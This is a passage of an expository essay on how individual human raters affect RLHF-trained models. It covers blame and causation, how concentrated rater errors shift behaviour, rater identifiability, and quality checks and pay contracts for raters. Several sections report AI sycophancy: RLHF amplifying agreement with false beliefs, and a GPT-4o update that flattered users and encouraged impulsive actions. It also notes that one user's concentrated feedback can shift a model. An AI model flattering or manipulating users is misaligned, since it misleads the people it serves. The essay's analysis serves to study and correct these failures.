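Measuring the model can't settle which rule is fair. Diehl and Wilson write that the axioms "only gain practical legitimacy through stakeholder agreement", and for payment an agreement may be enough. Five raters can accept equal pay per label before they start, without knowing whose vote will be superfluous. In the voting example, equal pay happens to give the same split as the Shapley value and is far easier to explain. The agreement can still be unfair, for example if the raters had no real choice, but it doesn't have to match some hidden fact about who caused what.

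### Does blame require making a difference?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shot changed whether the victim died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither shooter did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. It would be just as odd to use Shapley shares to assign each shooter half the blame, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total the way payments from a budget do.

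Some legal theories of causation also reject the simple removal test. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares a formal definition of causation with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Every rater in the 5–0 vote meets this test, because that rater and two others are enough to decide the vote, while the two others alone are not. If the five approved a dangerous answer, all five are causes of the approval under this test.

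Others think that people can't be blamed for an outcome if their own actions made no difference to it. In "It's Not *My* Fault" (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that no convincing moral principle forbids a single Sunday drive in a fuel-hungry car, because that drive alone makes no difference to climate change. A rater could make the same defense if the wrong label would have won without their vote. Blaming that rater for the result arguably means blaming them for their colleagues' votes.

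Shelly Kagan answers this sort of argument in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) by saying that people should consider the chance that their act will tip the balance. A rater usually doesn't know how the others will vote. If each of the other four errs 25% of the time, a wrong vote has a 21% chance of being decisive, so a rater who doesn't read the answers takes a substantial risk. Julia Nefsky objected in 2011 that in some collective harms no single act tips anything. Preference training falls between the two cases, since each label moves the model's parameters slightly but may never change an answer that anyone sees.

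Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame also takes uncertainty into account. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is roughly the responsibility they should have expected to bear. For the rater who votes wrongly without knowing the other votes, the expected responsibility is about 0.24. This combines the 21% chance of being one of exactly three wrong voters, with responsibility 1, and the smaller chances of being one of four or five, with responsibility 1/2 or 1/3.

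After the vote, though, the degree of responsibility is an odd measure of fault. A rater who approves a dangerous answer along with two others has a degree of 1. If all five raters approve it, the degree falls to 1/3, even though the rater was just as careless. Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure moral fault, which they say also depends on intentions and on the alternatives a person had. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) points out the same omissions.

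Under a theory based on duty, blame depends on the rater's conduct. A rater who agreed to read both answers and didn't has broken that agreement, whether the vote was decisive, unnecessary or correct by luck. A rater who read them carefully and missed an obscure drug interaction may have done nothing blameworthy. Halpern makes a similar point about a doctor whose treatment kills a patient, where legal responsibility may depend on what the doctor should have known. Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000), holding people accountable for a wrong they intentionally join in, whatever difference their own part makes. His view would cover raters who conspire to sabotage a model, but not five strangers who make the same honest mistake.

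Suppose a guideline wrongly told all five raters to approve a certain dose. Correcting one vote would have changed nothing, but correcting the guideline would have changed all five. The guideline's writer therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the simple removal test is enough to identify them.

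## When does one rater leave a visible mark on a model?

The careless rater among 200 was hard to detect because other raters had labeled plenty of similar pairs, random clicks favor no particular kind of answer, and the developer was looking at an average over all subjects. A rater can change a model visibly if they supply most of the labels on some subject and their errors all favor the same kind of answer. The developer will probably notice only by testing the behavior those labels affect.

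### Sixty percent of one subject

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 500 concern whether two drugs are safe to take together. One rater supplied 300 of these and another 200 on other subjects, so that rater supplied 0.5% of all the labels but 60% of those on drug combinations. Every rater normally gets 25% of labels wrong.

If the rater flips a coin on the drug questions, the noise rate on that subject rises to

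$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.25=0.40.$$

Now suppose the rater picks the worse answer every time, perhaps after misreading the guideline as asking which answer is more dangerous. The noise rate becomes

$$0.6\times1+0.4\times0.25=0.70,$$

so most labels on the subject now favor the worse answer. (A rater who reversed their own honest choices, including the mistaken ones, would be wrong 75% of the time. The noise rate would then be 55%, still enough to flip the majority.) But the always-wrong rater adds only 225 mistakes to the dataset, which raises its overall noise rate from 25% to 25.225%.

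Suppose every drug pair contains a cautious answer, which is correct, and a reckless one. If a share $p$ of the labels favors the cautious answer and the reward model fits that share exactly, Bradley-Terry gives a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty for departing from the original model. The table assumes the model gave both kinds of answer equally often before training.

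| Rater's behavior on drug questions | Noise on the subject | Noise in the dataset | Score gap | Cautious answers, $\beta=0.5$ | Cautious answers, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 25% | 25.000% | 1.10 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Coin flips | 40% | 25.075% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% |
| Always wrong | 70% | 25.225% | −0.85 | 16% | 0.02% |

With the weaker penalty, the coin flips do almost no harm, because training turns a 60% majority into near certainty. The same amplification makes the always-wrong rater's effect extreme. A real model would probably change less, since it doesn't reach the ideal solution and learns about caution from other subjects.

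If drug questions make up 0.5% of a general test and each reckless answer turns a win into a loss, the always-wrong rater lowers the overall win rate by 0.37 points at $\beta=0.5$. By the formula used earlier for the careless rater, the developer would need about 280,000 prompts per model to detect that drop. On a test of only drug questions, ten prompts per model would normally be plenty. Detecting the coin-flipping rater would take 3.6 million prompts per model on the general test and 55 on the drug test. Differences between training seeds could still obscure the coin-flipping rater's effect on a narrow subject, a drop from 90% to 69%, but they are much less likely to explain the always-wrong rater's drop to 16%.

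Robust training could make matters worse here. Hölder-DPO relies on most labels being correct, which is true of the dataset as a whole but not of the drug questions. If the model learns about drug combinations only from these 500 labels, it will probably fit the 350 wrong ones, and the loss will then suppress the 150 correct ones as outliers.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user's concentrated feedback can change a model's behavior for everyone, so the risk isn't limited to paid raters.

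### Why errors in one direction survive pooling

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, respond directly to the objection that a large dataset dilutes any bias. They propose that raters who work for a long time under stress, for instance with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state changes their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the pooled probability becomes

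$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the shift. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't reduce $f\delta$. It only lets the reward model learn the shifted preference more precisely.

The formula also applies to the drug example. The always-wrong rater has $f=0.6$ and $\delta=-0.75$, so the share of labels for the cautious answer drops from 75% to 30%. If the same rater's errors were spread evenly over the whole dataset, $f$ would be 0.005 and the share would drop by less than 0.4 points. Coin flips also shift the pooled share, but only toward 50%, so no number of them can reverse a majority.

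Even a small shift in raters' preferences can matter after training. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, the preference behind a fifth of the labels shifts by 15 percentage points toward one of two equally good answers, which moves the pooled preference for that answer from 50% to 53%. The reward model then scores it 0.12 higher than the other. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal model would choose it 77% of the time. They stress that their numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that such strain changes raters' preferences between a model's answers.

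A shift of this kind would leave a visible mark, but the mark would come from the group rather than any one rater. If 200 of 1,000 raters who contribute equally share the shift, removing one of them reduces the pooled shift from 3 points to 2.99. To remove the mark, the developer would have to change the working conditions or drop the whole group's labels.

Whether a biased reward changes the model's behavior also depends on what the model did before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change exactly for the ideal solution. Let $q$ be the probability that the original model shows some unwanted behavior on a prompt, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Training changes this probability by

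$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that show the behavior, $m_0$ is the average over answers that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. When $\beta$ is large, the sign depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When it is small, a few answers with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome, even if the other kind scores better on average.

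The factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero when the model is already sure of its answer. Suppose the model in the drug example had given the cautious answer 99% of the time before training. At $\beta=0.5$, the always-wrong rater would lower that to 95%, whereas a model that started at 50% would end at 16%. But prior knowledge doesn't fully protect the model. At $\beta=0.1$, the same rater would lower the rate from 99% to 2%.

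Shapira and colleagues also show how a bias toward agreement in the labels can create the reward gap. In their experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tried.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best public example of a developer tracing a model's odd habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen several "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

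OpenAI then found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". These figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it.

The Nerdy personality's instructions called for playful language, which could have explained part of the difference. To check whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. During training, creature mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to samples with those instructions.

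OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Rewarded answers contained more goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for further training, and those examples made the model likelier to mention goblins again. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

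In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

The comparisons on identical tasks are good evidence that the reward favored goblins. OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without that reward, so the evidence that it caused the wider habit is less direct. The habit was also unusually easy to investigate, because the reward pushed consistently in one direction and anyone could count the result. OpenAI says no sudden drop in a test score had pointed to the problem.

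### Flattery and user ratings

OpenAI's earlier investigation of sycophancy was less precise. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

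OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

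OpenAI's general tests did not detect the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

This account includes no measurement of how much sycophancy increased or how much each change contributed. Withdrawing the update restored the more balanced model but undid all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. The conclusion about user ratings is therefore more tentative than the one about the Nerdy reward.

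Both investigations led to a reward signal rather than a person. OpenAI doesn't say whether raters' labels helped create the Nerdy reward. The thumbs-up ratings came from people, but if very many users slightly prefer agreeable answers, deleting one user's ratings changes almost nothing. OpenAI didn't blame the users, and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

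### Raters have recognizable habits

If investigators can trace a habit to a reward, they might also be able to trace it to a rater. People who produce training data leave patterns in it. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT to recognize the five most productive crowdworkers in each of three datasets from the examples they had written. On CommonsenseQA, a set of about 11,000 questions, BERT's F1 scores for these workers were between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 is perfect). On MultiNLI, the much larger dataset that Koh and colleagues used to test influence functions, the scores were below 0.5.

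Geva and colleagues tested separately whether training on a worker's examples improved accuracy on that worker's other examples. They first trained BERT without any of the worker's examples and measured its accuracy on them. Then they moved 10 to 30% of those examples into the training data, replacing an equal number of others. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 questions, but barely changed on MultiNLI.

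This fits the conditions for a visible mark because a few workers wrote most of the two small datasets, including one who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the test focused on each worker's own examples. But these workers wrote whole questions or sentences, which show far more of a person's style than a choice between two answers written by a model.

Later researchers built models to predict how a particular person would label something. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represented each rater's tendencies as a learned list of numbers, which the model received along with the text. On an emotion dataset labeled by 82 people, this raised one model's accuracy at predicting individual raters' labels from 63% to 70%. A related method summarized each rater's other labels. Across four datasets with more than 50 raters each, the gains from the two methods ranged from 4% to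 17%.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the reasons that raters give. Four people labeled the same pairs of sentences and explained each decision. Explanations of the same pair tend to resemble each other whoever wrote them, so the researchers converted each annotation into a list of numbers and subtracted the part that reflected the sentences. A classifier then identified the rater 57.3% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

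Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each rater. This worked best when each rater had a separate set of added parameters. A single shared model that received the rater's ID as part of its input produced much less distinct imitations of the four raters, even though it was trained on all their data. Ordinary preference training also uses one shared set of parameters, but without the rater IDs.

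### Separating opposed raters without IDs

Pooled labels can sometimes show that raters disagree, even when nobody recorded who the raters were. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates one rater who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled choices, as if they came from one person, learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

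The researchers recovered both preferences by telling the model to expect two raters. Its predicted probability that a rater prefers cup $A$ to cup $B$ was

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}w_i\,\frac{p_i(A)}{p_i(A)+p_i(B)},$$

where $w_i$ is rater $i$'s share of the labels and $p_i$ describes how strongly that rater favors each temperature.

A simpler case shows how anonymous choices can contain this information. Suppose that 60% of choices favor hot coffee over lukewarm and 60% favor lukewarm over iced. If everyone shared one Bradley-Terry scale, 69% would favor hot over iced. But if 60% of the choices come from someone who always takes the hotter cup and 40% from someone who always takes the colder one, only 60% would favor hot over iced. The gap between 60% and the predicted 69% is a sign that more than one kind of rater made the choices.

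Dumoulin and colleagues had to know the number of raters in advance, and the method failed when they tried it on a language model with one simulated rater who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. Even in the coffee example, the method detects a taste for iced coffee but doesn't identify who has it, since each "rater" could equally be a large group of people with the same taste.

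Later theory suggests this difficulty is hard to avoid. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that fits a model by minimizing an average loss over the data can reliably estimate from anonymous labels alone how much raters' preferences vary, even with unlimited data. Most practical training uses such a method. The coffee simulation avoided this problem by making strong assumptions about the raters. Pairs of labels known to come from the same person are enough to overcome it, even if the developer doesn't know the person's name.

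Asking raters the same question twice can help show why they disagree. If 60% of labels favor one answer, perhaps 60% of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other, or perhaps every rater chooses it with a probability of 60%. The anonymous totals are the same in both cases, but if the developer asks the same people again, they will always repeat their choice in the first case and repeat it only 52% of the time in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) analyzes what developers can learn from repeated labels and from letting raters decline to choose, which would reveal raters who have no preference. It also proves that ordinary two-way labels alone aren't enough for decisions that depend on what a disagreement means.

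### A recognizable rater may have changed nothing

It is much easier to recognize a rater in the data than to find that rater's effect on a model trained on many raters' labels. Suppose a typical rater chooses the longer answer 55% of the time, but one rater does so 70% of the time. About 80 labels are enough to distinguish the two with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. But if the unusual rater supplies 0.5% of the dataset, their habit raises the overall preference for longer answers only from 55% to 55.075%, which would be extremely hard to detect in the model's average answer length.

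Some models are built to distinguish between raters and imitate them individually. Deng, Zhang and colleagues, for example, specified whose labels their model should predict. The model's success shows that those raters had consistent tendencies, but not that a model trained on everyone's labels would behave differently without one of them.

Finding the same habit in a rater and in the finished model doesn't show that the rater caused it, because other raters may share the habit or the model may have had it before preference training. If OpenAI had searched its raters for a fondness for goblins, it might well have found someone, but its evidence pointed to the reward for the Nerdy personality as the source of the model's habit. To show that a rater caused a habit, a developer would have to measure it in models trained with and without that rater's labels.

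## Can raters be held accountable without tracing their effect on the model?

A developer who wants to know whether a rater works carefully can check the rater's labels without training any models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) argues for this approach. It says that assessing a rater reliably from the finished model alone is "nearly impossible", because developers pool labels from many sources and nobody knows exactly how label quality affects model quality. This is true of the average rater, but it goes a little too far for someone who supplied a tenth of the labels, whose carelessness a developer might detect with a dozen training runs.

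### How often does a rater read the answers?

Liu and colleagues describe a rater by one number, $\eta$, the share of pairs that the rater reads properly. On the other pairs, the rater flips a coin. If 77% of careful people would choose the first answer in a pair, a rater who reads that pair properly has a 77% chance of choosing it. Careful raters therefore sometimes choose the less popular answer, so a single label can't prove that its rater was careless.

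In the expert check, a senior reviewer labels a random sample of the rater's pairs, and the company counts how often the two people agree. The probability of agreement is

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2},$$

where $c$ measures how clear the pairs are to both of them. It is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the probability that a careful rater chooses the first answer and $p_e$ is the same probability for the expert. If every pair has an obvious winner, $c$ is 1. If careful raters and the expert each choose the more popular answer 77% of the time, $c$ is about 0.3, and even a rater who reads everything agrees with the expert only 65% of the time. Raters and researchers agreed about as often (63%) in Anthropic's 2022 data.

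In the self-consistency check, the company shows a rater some pairs twice, far enough apart that the rater doesn't notice, and counts how often the two labels match. The formula is the same, but $c$ is now $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. With $\delta=0.1$, a rater who reads everything repeats their choice 95% of the time.

Suppose the company wants to tell a rater who reads 80% of the pairs from one who reads them all, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If the two raters would pass the check at rates $a_0$ and $a_1$, the number of items it needs is about

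$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\,\big[\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}+\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}\,\big]}{a_1-a_0}\right)^2.$$

| Check | $c$ | Agreement, reads 80% | Agreement, reads all | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | 0.90 | 86% | 95% | 107 |
| One expert, unclear pairs | 0.30 | 62% | 65% | 2,800 |
| One expert, clearer pairs | 0.46 | 68% | 73% | 1,100 |
| Majority view of a large panel, unclear pairs | 0.55 | 72% | 77% | 680 |

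On unclear pairs, the difference to detect is only three percentage points with the expert check, compared with nine with repeated pairs. A panel helps because its majority view is less random than one expert's opinion, but it costs far more per pair.

Liu and colleagues' own estimate for expert checks is lower, at 100 to 500 items on three of four datasets. It comes from a limit on every possible test. The probabilities of wrongly passing a careless rater and wrongly failing a careful one must add up to at least $\tfrac12e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels that the two raters would produce. This is a best case, because the limit applies even to a test that knows exactly what share of the population prefers each answer. On the fourth dataset, Skywork, most pairs have a clear winner and far fewer items are enough. (The calculation shows how clear the pairs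 are, not how actual raters behaved. GPT-4 labeled one of the three datasets, UltraFeedback.)

Liu and colleagues imagine a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week. If an expert checked even a few hundred of those each week, the expert would be redoing a large part of the rater's work. The company might as well hire experts to do the labeling, but it would then need someone to check the experts.

The figures in the table assume that the company already knows $c$ and inspects a random sample, and that a rater is equally likely to skip any pair. The formula for repeats also assumes that a rater who read a pair the first time reads it the second time. If a rater's attention on the second pass is instead independent of the first, the rater who reads 80% of pairs matches their own earlier choice only 79% of the time, and about 40 repeats are enough.

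The assumption that careless raters choose at random is a more serious problem. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer would make the same choice both times, so the company should swap the two answers on the second showing. But swapping won't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer.

### Do careful people repeat their choices?

Liu and colleagues assume that careful raters rarely change their minds, and in their simulations the repeat rate never falls below 90%. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who compared the same answers again after three days preferred the same one in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Where their original preference had been slight, the figure was 58.6%. If careful raters match themselves only 68% of the time, the company needs about 1,900 repeats instead of 107 and loses most of the advantage over the expert check.

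That study is small, and its participants could also answer "about the same", which may have lowered the agreement rate. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even after a long wait and with the order of the answers reversed. But a shift of one point can turn "about the same" into a preference, so this result doesn't show that people repeat their choices 95% of the time.

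People have no stable preference about some pairs. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable preference. A company that repeated such items to check raters' consistency would be blaming raters for a problem with the items.

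Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each rater then gets 100 repeats, which is nearly enough to detect someone who reads only 80% of the pairs, if careful raters give the same answer both times on 95% of repeats.

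Finding a rater who clicks at random takes far less data. Eleven repeated comparisons are enough if careful raters give the same answer again 95% of the time, and about 80 are enough if they do so 68% of the time. Raters who make very few comparisons remain a problem, since the median rater in Community Alignment made only 67 in total.

### Paying raters for careful work

A company that can measure a rater's care can also tie pay to it. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company offers a contract and the rater then decides how many pairs to read. Reading more pairs takes more effort, and the rater dislikes uncertain pay. Ideally the company would see $\eta$ directly and pay for exactly the care it wanted, but it sees only the results of $n$ checks.

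One option is a bonus for passing a threshold, such as 90 matches out of 100 repeats. With the 95% and 86% match rates from the table, a rater who reads everything would get the bonus 99% of the time, and one who reads 80% of the pairs would get it 16% of the time. Another option is linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of matches. Compared with the ideal, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to

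$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for the bonus and }\ \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ for linear pay},\qquad I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta_*^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the information in one check and $\eta_*$ is the level of care the company would choose in the ideal case. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3 with a bonus and by 4 with linear pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract makes the loss shrink faster than $1/n$. If the company wants raters to read 80% of the pairs, a repeat with $c=0.9$ provides about 18 times as much information as an expert check with $c=0.3$.

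The loss arises because a careful rater can fail some checks through bad luck and wants extra pay for that risk. One unlucky mismatch reduces linear pay only a little but can cost the rater an entire bonus. If the rater cared only about average pay, the company could reach the ideal with any number of checks.

These results come from theory and simulation, not from a trial on workers. In the simulations, the best contract for the company leaves the rater no better off than if they had turned the job down, so the company keeps all the gains from better monitoring. In the model, raters can pass more checks only by reading more. In practice, a rater paid for matching their own earlier choices could pick the longer answer every time, and the company would be paying for bias. To catch this, the company could mix in pairs where the shorter answer is known to be better.

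### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When several raters label the same pairs, a company can estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records with measurement errors.

The calculation can start by treating the majority's choice on each pair as correct and scoring every rater against it. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to raters who scored well, and rescores the raters against the new answers, repeating both steps until the estimates settle. When there are only two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the vote of a rater with accuracy $a$ has weight $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, so a rater who is right 90% of the time counts more than five times as much as one who is right 60%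 of the time.

Three raters are enough to show why agreement contains this information. If raters 1 and 2 make independent mistakes, their agreement rate $A_{12}$ satisfies

$$2A_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1),$$

and the same holds for the other two combinations. Rater 1's accuracy therefore follows from

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. Their accuracies are then 90%, 80% and 60%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so the company also has to assume that most raters do better than chance.)

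The method fails badly when raters share a habit. Suppose raters 1 and 2 always choose the longer answer, which is correct 70% of the time, while rater 3 reads carefully and is correct 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and each agrees with rater 3 on 66% of pairs. The formula gives the two careless raters an accuracy of 100% and the careful one 66%, so a company that relied on it would dismiss the careful rater.

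Companies that grade essays use related methods to separate a grader's habits from the quality of the essays. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to OpenAI's summarization data, in which 15 raters gave summaries of news articles scores from 1 to 7. The model is

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}.$$

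The left side compares the probability that rater $j$ gives summary $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$ with the probability of a score one point lower. The summary's quality is $\theta_n$, the criterion's difficulty is $\delta_i$, and the rater's severity is $\rho_j$. The last term, $\tau_{jk}$, describes how the rater uses the scale.

Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stayed near the middle of the scale for many of the summarization systems, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend examining that rater's work more closely. Adjusting for these habits moved two systems trained on human feedback to the top of the rankings, ahead of the human-written summaries. The new ranking is weaker evidence than the findings about individual raters, because the researchers had to fit a separate model for each system when a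 joint one didn't work, so the adjusted scores may not share a common scale.

Severity matters less for preference pairs, because a rater who takes two points off every answer still prefers the same one, unless both scores hit the bottom of the scale. But overlap between raters is just as necessary. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item, with enough shared items to link the raters. A dataset with one label per pair has no such links.

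Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way to estimate attention without overlap or repeats. They consider chatbot users, who choose between two answers to their own questions. One answer comes from a stronger model, which the population prefers with probability $\mu$. A user who pays attention a share $\eta$ of the time should choose the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12).$$

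If $\mu$ is 70%, about 60 choices can distinguish an attentive user from one who clicks at random. The company has to measure $\mu$ separately, because a fully attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ and a user with $\eta=0.2$ and $\mu=1$ both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. The method also treats a user who prefers the weaker model's style as inattentive.

### Consistent raters who are wrong

The rater who misread the guideline and always chose the more dangerous answer about drug combinations would pass a self-consistency check, as would a rater who consistently reads "helpful" differently from the company. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the check.

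An expert check would catch the drug rater quickly if it included enough drug questions. Asking for reasons might catch the mistake sooner. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters mark whether each answer leaks sensitive information or leaves out something relevant, choose between the answers, and explain their choice. A language model then checks whether the explanation supports the choice, but is told not to judge which answer is better. The drug rater might pass that check, but a person who read "I chose B because it is more dangerous" would see the misunderstanding at once. However, writing explanations takes time, and a careless rater could have a chatbot write them.

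Majority opinion can't show which raters applied the criteria correctly, as in the example of the two raters who preferred longer answers. If raters might share a misunderstanding, an expert still has to compare a sample of their labels with the written criteria. One check can cover a whole group, so the developer doesn't need a separate one for each rater.

### Raters who disagree with the majority

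Agreement checks can also penalize people for unpopular opinions. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, if a rater reads every pair but has the opposite of the usual preference on one pair in ten, $c$ falls from 0.3 to 0.24 and agreement with the expert falls to 62%. A rater with ordinary preferences who skips a fifth of the pairs has the same agreement rate, so an expert check can't distinguish the two, however many labels it covers. Self-consistency checks have an advantage here, because a rater with unusual but stable opinions passes them.

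Filtering out inconsistent raters can still change which opinions count, as in the reversal of 18.6% of harm verdicts mentioned earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues based that figure on data from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were borderline by design.

The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of filtering. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues compare simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half reversed 11 (7.3%). These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the figure in the main text seems to combine two different comparisons. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, since small panels often split closely on borderline prompts.

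Ghafouri and colleagues also use "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. No rater in this dataset saw the same prompt twice, so they measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to random groups of that person's scores. But Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. A careful rater should score a question about preventing self-harm very differently from a request for methods, and the measure can count that difference as inconsistency.

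The more consistent half of raters also rated content 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only those raters would remove lenient judgements and make a model's safety training stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that this filter wouldn't mainly remove one social group. They say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

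A company can also keep the raters who differ and adjust for the difference. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, had eight mental health clinicians rate possible answers to ambiguous questions about triage and medical records. They kept questions on which the clinicians disagreed, because that ambiguity was what they wanted to capture, and estimated the probability that clinician $a$ prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ as

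$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\gamma_a+\alpha_a(\beta_i-\beta_j)]}}.$$

The scores $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every clinician. The slope $\alpha_a$ measures how sharply a clinician separates the answers, and the offset $\gamma_a$ allows for other personal differences, so strict and generous clinicians can both contribute. But the shared scores still impose one ranking. A clinician who ranks the answers differently for good reasons will tend to get a slope near zero, as would someone who responds at random.

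### What provenance records can show

Provenance records describe where data came from and what was done to it. For a preference label, a useful record would include a coded ID for the rater, the version of the instructions, the order of the two answers, the time, any later correction by a reviewer, and the training runs that used the label. With these, an auditor could establish whether a disputed label was used to train a released model, whether the rater or a reviewer made the final choice, and whether errors became more common when the instructions changed.

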